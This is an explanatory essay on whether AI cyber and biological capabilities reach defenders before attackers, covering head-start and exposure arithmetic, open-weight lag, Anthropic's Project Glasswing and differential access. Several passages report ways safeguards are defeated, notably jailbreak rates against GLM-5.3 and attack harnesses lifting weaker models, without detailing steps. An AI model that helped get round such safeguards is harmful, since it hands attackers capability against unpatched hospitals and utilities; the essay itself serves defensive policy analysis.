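# Whether AI helps defenders before it helps attackers: software security, biological countermeasures and public information

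## What it means for defence to come first

Artificial intelligence is a dual-use technology, meaning that people can use the same system to protect or to harm. A model that designs proteins can help a laboratory make a medicine or a toxin, and a model that writes persuasive text can correct or spread false beliefs. Much of the debate over whether AI makes the world safer is therefore about whether defenders get practical use out of an ability before attackers do. The answer can differ between computer security, defence against disease and public information, and it depends a good deal on what "before" means.

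Software is the simplest case. A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens a system's security, and an exploit is a working way to take advantage of it. When the maker of a program learns of a vulnerability, it writes a patch, which is corrected code that the owners of affected machines then have to install. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day if attackers use it before any fix exists, and an n-day if the flaw is already public, or the fix already out, but some machines are still unpatched.

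An AI system that finds vulnerabilities can help both defenders and attackers. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe how Google used AI to find a bug in the database engine SQLite that human reviewers had missed, in time to fix it before the faulty code was released. An intruder who used the same kind of tool on software already in use could find a zero-day. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders better access to AI, gives the similar example of automated penetration testing, in which the same software can show an owner which weak points to repair or an intruder where to get in.

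According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre holds that defenders' success will depend on adopting AI at least as quickly as their adversaries do. This standard is unclear unless one specifies which event to time.

### Four dates

At least four events are candidates, and they can lie months or years apart:

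- The demonstration date, when someone shows that an AI system can do the task at all.
- The defender date, when the people who protect a system or a population can use the ability in their ordinary work.
- The attacker date, when attackers can use an equivalent ability. They might misuse a commercial service, or they might download an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run outside the developer's control.
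- The protection date, when the defence is working where the people at risk are, as a patch on their machines or a vaccine in their arms.

Demonstrating a tool does not by itself protect anyone. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange (2025) writes that "the tool isn't the defence". He criticises papers on AI tools for biology that promise faster vaccines when nobody has checked whether vaccine developers need the tool, whether it beats what they already have, or whether they can fit it into their work without losing a month to bad documentation.

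The dates can be far apart. Suppose an AI developer announces that its model can find a serious kind of flaw in code that opens image files. Phones and hospital scanners both contain such code.

| Day | What happens | Which date it is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The developer publishes its result | Demonstration |
| 1 February | Software makers whom the developer has vetted get the model | Defender |
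| 1 March | They find a flaw in a common image library and issue a patch | |
| 8 March | Phones install the patch automatically | Protection, for phone owners |
| 1 June | An open-weight model with the same ability comes out | Attacker |
| 1 December | A hospital patches its scanners at the yearly service | Protection, for the hospital |

The defenders got the ability four months before the attackers, and phone owners never noticed anything. But the hospital ran its scanners for six months with a flaw that attackers had the means to find, so defence did not come first for the hospital, even though defenders got the ability earlier.

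The stretch from the defender date to the attacker date is the head-start window; call its length $h$. Call the time from the defender date to the protection date $r$. The exposure period, during which attackers have the ability and the defence is not yet in place, then lasts

$$\max(0,\; r - h).$$

For the hospital, $r$ is ten months and $h$ is four, so it is exposed for six months. For phone owners, $r$ is about five weeks, so they are not exposed at all. Adding two months to the head start would shorten the hospital's exposure by as much as cutting two months from the installation delay. But lengthening $h$ means keeping the ability away from attackers, and probably from many honest users as well, while shortening $r$ means sending an engineer to the scanners.

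An exposed hospital is harmed only if somebody chooses to attack it. Murphy and Stone argue that many badly defended organisations have escaped so far because skilled attackers are few and such targets seemed hardly worth their time. They argue that cheap AI labour will weaken this accidental protection.

Delays like the hospital's are common. Murphy and Stone cite a British government finding that only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. For critical infrastructure, the delay can last years or even decades, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), because some systems cannot stop running, some depend on old software for compatibility, and in some cases the company that wrote the software has gone out of business. The protection date therefore varies across a population, and an average would hide the people who are protected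 last.

### Timing and the offence-defence balance

People often conflate the timing of attack and defence with the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to prevent it. The idea comes from the study of war. The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed it in 1978 as a way to judge how likely conflict is, reasoning that states have less reason to attack when defence has the advantage. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) cites the rule of thumb that an invading force needs to be three times as large as the defending force. He adds that people commonly believe offence has the advantage in computer security, though there is no consensus.

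A ratio of costs has no date in it. Defence can be the better investment in the long run while attackers profit first. Murphy and Stone, drawing on work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, explain how this can happen with software. An intruder needs one vulnerability that the defender has missed, whereas the defender has to look for all of them. But any fixed piece of software contains a finite number, so a defender who spends enough could plausibly find the lot. Until that point the intruder has the easier job. (Software seldom stays fixed, of course. New features bring new flaws, and sometimes repairs do too.)

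Conversely, defenders can get the better tool first and still fail to produce a working defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein predictor that may still not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker model. In the formula, $r$ is then very long or infinite, so no realistic head start covers it.

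### Choosing the order

The proposal that societies should deliberately choose which technologies arrive first got its present name, "differential technological development", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to human survival. He argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, but that people can still affect how fast various technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He concluded that they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For biology, he had in mind vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics.

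Writing about nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted societies to deploy defences before offensive capabilities reached many independent powers. He called the gap between a dangerous invention and adequate defences a "period of vulnerability". His test is demanding because it compares the date when attackers gain a capability with the date when people are protected from it, so a defence that exists only in a laboratory would not pass.

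In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) put the idea in a form that research funders could apply. They proposed changing the relative timing of innovations to reduce a specific risk, and named safety, defensive and substitute technologies as the three types worth advancing. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives examples in a separate chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. Carbon capture is a safety technology because it makes a fossil-fuel plant itself less harmful. Seat belts are defensive because they protect people in a car without changing its basic technology. Clean energy is a substitute. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues' working-paper abstract adds that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, which matters for AI because some of that spread has already happened.

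Sandberg's best current example is encryption. A full-scale quantum computer would break most of the encryption now in use, and cryptographers have known this early enough to race to put resistant systems in place first. The danger was foreseeable and the remedy acts directly on it. He expects the approach to work less well where effects are indirect, or for general-purpose technologies, whose consequences are mixed and hard to predict. AI as a whole is one of the most general-purpose technologies, so a tool that repairs one class of software flaw is a much better candidate for this approach.

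Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought the idea to a wider audience and gave it a political slant in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls his version d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. He argues that where defence is easy, people need less central control to be safe. Mountains make Switzerland easier to defend, for example, and a society that can make vaccines quickly has less need to go after people for spreading a disease. He also distinguishes cyber defence, where people can usually agree on who the attacker is, from what he calls info defence, where they often can't.

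In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin described the criticism he found most compelling, which was about timing. The world could build all these defences if it had half a century to prepare, but human-level AI might be three years off and superintelligence another three after that, so it is also necessary to slow the dangerous things down. In response, he discussed legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, a standing capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. In effect, he moved from shortening $r$ to lengthening $h$.

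### Objections

Some critics doubt that anyone can sort technologies into offensive and defensive. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds that well-informed people hold opposite views on this and that each side calls its own view obvious. A missile shield may make a country readier to strike by reducing its fear of retaliation. Even a vaccine can serve an attacker who denies it to the other side. Nielsen also suspects that few people would now agree with Bostrom's 2002 paper, which recommended getting superintelligence early because it would reduce other risks.

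Lohn makes a related complaint, that writers use "the balance" to mean the likelihood of war, the cost of operations, the extent of damage, the power to coerce and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Even cost is hard to pin down: he had earlier shown that published estimates for offensive operations vary by six orders of magnitude. He concludes that a single balance is "probably not feasible or even desirable" to define, and asks instead how AI changes the current situation. He reviews nine arguments for an attacker's advantage in cyber conflict, nine for a defender's and forty-eight further claims about the character of such conflict, then lists forty-four ways in which AI might matter, with no overall winner. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) reaches a similar view of AI in general,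 arguing that the same system can favour offence in one domain and defence in another, depending on who can access it, how easily they can modify it, what safeguards it has and the society around it.

These objections seriously weaken any plan to "accelerate defence" across the board. They are less damaging to a narrow claim that defence came first for a particular flaw, a particular group of attackers and a particular hospital's machines. Nielsen accepts that it is often reasonably clear whether current technologies raise or lower risk; his worry is about long-range guesses. The missile shield remains a problem even for narrow claims, because we can't tell from the date protection arrives what its owner will do next.

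Efforts to speed up protective uses of AI may also make no difference. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for the research organisation Forethought, favour such efforts over slowing down risky uses, partly because one willing group can act without anyone's consent. They concede, however, that market forces or better technology might outweigh anything the group does. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, or a charity may fund work that a company would have paid for anyway. Cheaper automation may later let anyone repeat the project for almost nothing, or a new method may make it obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software.

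They reply that a gain can be worth having even if it doesn't last. If the market takes a year or two to catch up, and a serious threat arrives in that time, the early start will have been worthwhile. They also advise choosing work that the market rewards poorly, or that AI will be slow to automate because it needs human input or experiments on biological timescales. For software, this suggests focusing less on tools that find flaws and more on getting patches onto old machines in organisations that spend little on security. AI developers have strong commercial reasons to make their models good at code and will do so without encouragement, but there is no similar incentive to get those patches installed.

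### What sets the dates

Three things decide the dates for any given task. One is access, meaning who may use a capable model and how long everyone else has to wait. Developers can make the defender date earlier through differential access, which means giving vetted defenders an ability sooner, or with fewer restrictions, than other people. Defenders don't get this advantage by default, and Moulange worries that the scientists who do the most relevant work on countermeasures may have the worst access to AI, partly because government computer systems and procurement are so slow to change.

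Another is how much reliability each side needs. The defender date and the attacker date both depend on a usefulness threshold, the level of capability and reliability at which an AI system becomes worth using for the task. The threshold may differ between the two sides. Lohn lists defenders' need for reliability among the attackers' advantages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no combination of methods yet ensures the high reliability that critical domains require. Attackers who get a model months after defenders could therefore still be the first to find it useful.

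The last is the time it takes to test a fix or a drug, produce enough of it, and get it to the people who need it.

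## How long defenders keep a head start

A new AI capability usually starts inside one company and spreads in roughly six stages:

1. One laboratory trains a model that can do the task, and only its own staff can use it.
2. The laboratory gives access to vetted partners. They normally use the model over the internet, while its weights (the trained parameters) stay on servers that the laboratory or its cloud provider controls.
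3. The laboratory releases the model to everyone, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests.
4. Rival laboratories build models that are as good, and set access rules of their own.
5. Somebody publishes an open-weight model that is as good. From then on nobody can withdraw it.
6. The capability runs on cheap hardware, so users need neither a data centre nor a company willing to rent them one.

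The order of the stages can change. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta had made it available to researchers on request, which took it from the second stage to the fifth. Defenders outside the laboratory get their head start at the second stage. They lose it at the third if attackers can get round the safeguards. Otherwise they lose it at the fifth, or earlier if someone steals the weights.

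### Falling costs

The last two stages come mainly from falling costs. Better algorithms and chips make it cheaper every year to train a model to a given level. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 using computing worth at least $4.6 million by one estimate. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, an estimated 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3.

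In their 2023 paper on the diffusion of AI capabilities, Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that greater compute efficiency has two effects. More developers can reach a given level of capability (the access effect), and every developer can get further on the same budget (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, and they can stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

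A toy calculation makes the point. Suppose that a dollar buys $g$ times as much effective training each year. A developer who spends $1/n$ as much as the leader then reaches the leader's present level after

$$\frac{\ln n}{\ln g} \text{ years.}$$

Mosaic's figure gives $g \approx 3.2$, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is two years behind and one with a hundredth is four years behind. The leader keeps advancing too, so the gap between them doesn't shrink. This helps a defender who only needs a better model than the attacker's. But if an attacker can do serious damage with a model at some fixed level of capability, the leader's progress doesn't stop attackers from reaching that level.

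### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner builds her argument on this difference in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A government can learn who is building the most advanced systems by watching the few largest computing clusters, but to stop novices from hacking a power grid, it has to restrict something that gets cheaper every year. Toner compares stopping novices to nuclear control in a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in ordinary soil made anyone with a large plot of land a suspect.

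Toner criticizes *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper proposes keeping dangerous models from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. Toner doesn't reject these measures, but she expects them only to buy time. She calls that time an adaptation buffer, the period between when frontier models gain a capability and when widely available models do. During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. Much of the preparation needs no AI. Her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning how an economy would recover from a large cyberattack, and stockpiling protective equipment.

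Toner thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability, and forecasters can lengthen it by predicting the capability sooner. Earlier predictions help because her buffer starts once people can clearly foresee a capability, even if nobody has it yet. In 2025 she thought it had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens. The head-start window is narrower because it starts only when defenders can use the model.

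She admits that the buffer might be too short or the preparations too hard. She also worries that someone will find a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. There is some evidence for this second worry. According to CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, the consultancy Booz Allen scored 18 models on offensive hacking. Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored highest, with 80 points, while the company's much weaker Claude Sonnet scored 13. But when the testers connected Sonnet to an attack harness (software that gives a model hacking tools and keeps it on task), it performed about as well as Mythos. If real attackers can do the same, some of them did not need to wait for a better model.

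### From dates to damage

If $D$, $A$ and $P$ are the defender, attacker and protection dates, the exposure period is

$$E = \max(0,\; P - A).$$

This agrees with the earlier formula, $\max(0, r - h)$, because $r = P - D$ and $h = A - D$, so $D$ cancels. Giving a software maker a model one month sooner therefore does nothing for its customers unless their fixes also arrive sooner. If the maker gets access in April and doesn't look at its code until July, it has wasted the first three months.

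The formula counts days, and an exposed day can be harmless or ruinous. As a rough guide,

$$\text{expected loss} \approx E \times a \times p \times c,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempted attacks a day, $p$ the chance that one succeeds and $c$ the cost when it does. Delaying the spread of a model shortens $E$ by moving $A$. Bernardi and colleagues are mainly interested in everything else. They use the word "adaptation" for measures that take the spread of AI as given and reduce the harm that follows, much as sea walls take climate change as given.

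They sort adaptations by which step between use and harm each one interrupts. Avoidance lowers $a$ by making people less likely or less able to attempt an attack. Defence lowers $p$, and remedy lowers $c$. For attacks on critical infrastructure, they suggest better detection of intruders and international justice agreements as avoidance, AI-assisted security and information-sharing networks as defence, and spare capacity, repair plans and compensation as remedy. They offer these as prompts for brainstorming and don't claim that any particular measure is worth its cost. Still, the scheme is useful for organisations that can't change $P$. For example, a hospital that has to wait a year to patch its scanners can keep offline backups in the meantime.

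### The open-weight lag

Evaluators measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding the closed model with the most similar scores and counting the months between the two releases. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both did this in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's lag across all capabilities (CAISI, 2026) and, in a separate assessment, matched GLM-5.2 to earlier American models (CAISI, 2026).

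| Open-weight model | What the evaluators compared | Lag | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Capabilities overall | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Capabilities overall | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack on a company network | Just under 7 months | AISI |

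Both models were closer to the frontier on short cyber tasks than overall. The cyber lag was 6 to 10 months in AISI's earlier tests of open models released between January and September 2025, so it has shrunk. AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has only a few of them, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

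These lags are shorter than spending alone would suggest. In the toy calculation, with Mosaic's rate of progress, a developer seven months behind would be spending about half as much as the leader. Efficiency may have risen faster than Mosaic's rate, and followers can also copy, for example by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, consider distillation extremely hard to stop. If they are right, even a well-guarded release may shorten the head start a little, because it gives rivals more outputs to train on.

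The price of using a given level of capability is also falling, but at a very uneven rate. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. The first difference is a factor of 2.5 and the second a factor of 45, too far apart to support a single annual rate. Both comparisons also use advertised prices, which may not reflect what the computing costs.

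The strongest open models are still some way from the sixth stage, running on cheap hardware. Toner writes that tasks that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.2 has a base model of 700 billion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, that takes about 350 gigabytes of memory, and a top gaming card has 32. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many. But an attacker can rent the hardware. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2. Smaller models are also improving, and CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers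 are increasingly worried about them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented head start so far is the one Anthropic gave selected organisations in 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities and write working exploits for them without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to release the model generally. Instead it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so their head start probably began in March.

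On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had so far found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as the company knew, any other developer had built safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber abilities.

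A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a successor in two versions, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*. Vetted defenders got Claude Mythos 5, while everyone else got Claude Fable 5. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* describes Fable 5 as the same underlying model with more safeguards, which pass questions on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In effect, Anthropic withheld much of the cyber ability from everyone else so that it didn't have to sort good requests from bad ones.

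The general release came on 9 June, 63 days after the restricted one, but that gap is not the length of the defenders' head start. If the safeguards worked, attackers gained little from the general release. Ordinary defenders also gained little, because the weaker model answered their questions about flaws in their own software too.

#### When others caught up

How quickly rival laboratories caught up with Mythos depends on the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, and AISI counts the two among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5's similar scores on a range of cyber benchmarks. By July a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was ahead of Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance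 from just four months*. But on Booz Allen's index, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46 to Mythos's 80, and Mythos was the only model to complete a whole intrusion unaided. Booz Allen expected most of the other models to catch up within six months.

A rival that also vets its users doesn't directly give attackers access when it catches up, so the date an open-weight model catches up matters more. That date is also easier to determine. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had not caught up as of July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a test on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

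On 14 August, the Beijing company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It then published them, so attackers had them from about 28 August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues conclude that the model can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They published this for Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to call a free competitor dangerous. But Nathan Lambert, who generally defends open models, also holds that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). Since people on opposite sides of the argument agree on the model, late August is a fairly solid date for when attackers gained this capability.

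7 April and 28 August were 143 days apart, or nearly five months. AISI had warned that its estimate of four to seven months might not hold for the April jump, but the gap fell within that range. Anthropic was less accurate. On 2 June it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and the first open-weight one arrived less than three months later.

The head start was much shorter for defenders who got in later:

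| Defenders | Mythos-class access from Anthropic | Head start over open-weight users |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | 7 April, or some weeks earlier | 143 days or more |
| Organisations invited in June | 2 June at the earliest | 87 days at most |
| Security teams admitted under the October rules | 6 October at the earliest | None: at least 39 days behind |

The last row is the clearest case of a restriction delaying defenders. For 39 days or more, an anonymous user could download GLM-5.3, a Mythos-class model, with fewer formalities than a hospital's security team had to complete to use Mythos itself. The delayed teams could also use GLM-5.3, and some had vetted access to other models.

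Lambert doubts that the head start helped much. In early October he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, because GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month and little had visibly changed. He was less comfortable after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures later that month, but largely stood by the claim. His comparison doesn't account for the software flaws that Glasswing partners had been fixing since spring, before people downloaded GLM-5.3 in September. Attackers with the same ability in April would have found those flaws still open. We would therefore expect a quiet September whether the head start had worked or had been unnecessary.

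### Who gets in first

*Asymmetry by Design*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes three forms of differential access, which get stricter as the capability gets more dangerous:

- *Promote access* suits low-risk capabilities. Anyone may use them, and developers actively encourage important defenders to do so.
- *Manage access* suits medium-risk ones. Developers control who gets the tool and put certain defenders first.
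- *Deny by default* suits the most dangerous. Only selected defenders get in.

Even the strictest approach gives some defenders access. Glasswing's April terms are closest to "deny by default", although Ee and Kraprayoon, who co-wrote the IAPS report, call the programme "managed access". In 2025 they proposed small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all three of which became Glasswing partners.

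In April, OpenAI was preparing a model similar to Mythos for only a small set of firms in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Ee and Kraprayoon describe how OpenAI then took a broader approach than Anthropic, giving qualifying defenders tiered access to GPT-5.4-Cyber and calling this "controlled acceleration". On 7 May it widened access to the newer GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted security professionals, the security blog infosecge reports in *The AI cyber race* (2026). Wider access lets more defenders use the models early, but it also creates more accounts that an attacker could steal or obtain by lying.

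Anthropic moved in the same direction in October, when it merged Glasswing with a second programme, which gave vetted teams its Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) sets out the new tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reported flaws |
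| Red Team | The above, plus authorised test attacks | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Testing safety-critical systems such as power grids and flight systems, with the fewest restrictions | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government, including existing Glasswing members |

The price has also fallen. Once a participant's free credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 for a later model in the family, less than a third as much.

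#### Checking the developer's claims

Restricted access makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model is as dangerous as its developer claims, as Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge. The developer decides who may test the model, and gains publicity if people find it frightening. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the bug analyses that Anthropic had publicised. That weakens the case for restricting access somewhat, but analysing a known bug is easier than finding a new one.

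Anthropic made some of its claims checkable by publishing cryptographic hashes of its secret descriptions of unfixed flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April. This proves that Anthropic knew about the flaw, but not that the model found it unaided. Independent testing by bodies such as AISI gives stronger evidence of how capable a model is.

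#### Theft and failed safeguards

Defenders also lose their head start if attackers get the model early. Glasswing partners use the model through Anthropic's own service or one of three large cloud providers, so they have no weights to pass on, which makes a leak like Llama's less likely. A capable state might still break into the servers and steal the weights. If nobody noticed the theft, defenders would keep planning as if they still had a head start.

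Safeguards can fail as well, and they fail much more easily on open-weight models. Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. The training comes with the weights, but AISI notes that users can often undo it easily. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. However, they work at Anthropic and were testing their own product against a competitor's, and a skilled attacker would also try more sophisticated techniques.

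Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which gave defenders a small head start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release. But two weeks is barely enough time to find flaws, let alone to get fixes installed on other people's machines.

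#### Organisations left out

By June, Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so it had admitted at most one in a thousand. The partners' work also helps people outside the group, because when Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Anthropic says it chose partners for this kind of reach, and estimated that a major attack on most of those invited in June could affect more than 100 million people.

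The argument doesn't cover organisations with their own software or with old equipment that no partner maintains. Ee and Kraprayoon worry mainly about these "trailing-edge" organisations, such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities. Security companies have little incentive to build products for such a small and scattered market, and a water utility can't do much with a login and free credits.

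They want governments to use the head start the way the United States used Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. Officials would decide which defenders need help first, pay to turn general models into tools that suit a hospital or a utility, and send engineers to install them. The American health research agency ARPA-H already has one such effort, which is putting more than $40 million into automated tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. One of its teams is building full-scale digital copies of hospitals to test the tools on. A hospital can't try out a tool on scanners while patients are inside them, so it needs good evidence that the tool is reliable before using it.

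## Why attackers can use less reliable AI than defenders

An AI system that fails nine times out of ten can still be useful to an intruder, who can run it repeatedly, keep the one result that works, and leave other people to deal with any damage from the failures. The same system can be useless to a hospital that needs to patch its scanners, because the hospital can't try ten patches on them when nine would stop them working. A model can therefore become useful for attack long before it becomes useful for defence, even if both sides get it on the same day.

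*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) lists attackers' tolerance for failure among the usual reasons for thinking that AI favours attackers. It also lists defenders' need to stop every attack and the slow deployment of repairs.

A little algebra shows how much reliability each side needs. Suppose that one attempt costs $c$, that a success is worth $B$ to whoever runs the tool, and that a failure costs that person $F$. If the attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it is worth making when $pB$ exceeds $c + (1-p)F$, or in other words when

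$$p > \frac{c + F}{B + F}.$$

Here $c$ is $46, AISI's estimate of the cost of one long attempt at its simulated network with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The other figures here are invented.

| Who runs the tool | Value of a success | Cost of a failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker who loses nothing by failing | $10,000 | $0 | 0.5% |
| Attacker who may lose access by failing | $10,000 | $5,000 | 34% |
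| Defender who tries each patch on a copy first | $10,000 | $500 | 5% |
| Defender who patches the live system | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | 99% |

How reliable an AI needs to be depends much more on how much a failure would harm its user than on whether the user is attacking or defending. Attackers can usually use less reliable AI because a failed attempt usually does them little harm. But a defender with a safe place to test patches can use less reliable AI than an attacker who has to worry about getting caught.

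### Retries and coverage

If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ of them is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts, which cost roughly $1,000 at AISI's price. If the chance per attempt falls to 1%, the attacker needs about 230 attempts and $10,600 for the same overall chance.

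A defender's chance of fixing every flaw falls as the number of flaws grows. If a tool fixes each flaw independently with probability $q$, it fixes all $m$ of them with probability $q^m$. With 100 flaws and 99% reliability on each, that probability is 37%. The tool would have to be 99.9% reliable on each flaw for a 90% chance of fixing them all.

The defender is safer than the 37% chance of fixing all 100 flaws suggests, because the tool leaves one flaw on average and an intruder still has to find it. If the intruder has a 5% chance of finding and exploiting any given flaw, the chance of a break-in is more than 99% with all 100 flaws open and about 5% after the repairs. Fixing every flaw matters most against an attacker who is nearly certain to find any that remain.

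Both calculations also assume that failures are independent, but AI agents' failures are far from independent. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, runs an agent six times on each of its test tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a similar finding across many models. Every run had the same outcome in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

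This makes retries much less valuable. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks where its results vary. One try then completes 50% of all the tasks, two tries 58%, and no number of tries more than 67%. If the attempts were independent, two tries would complete 75% and five would complete 97%. (Some of the apparently hopeless tasks may not be hopeless. An agent with a 5% chance on a task fails six times in a row about three times out of four, so an attacker who can afford 200 attempts might still succeed.)

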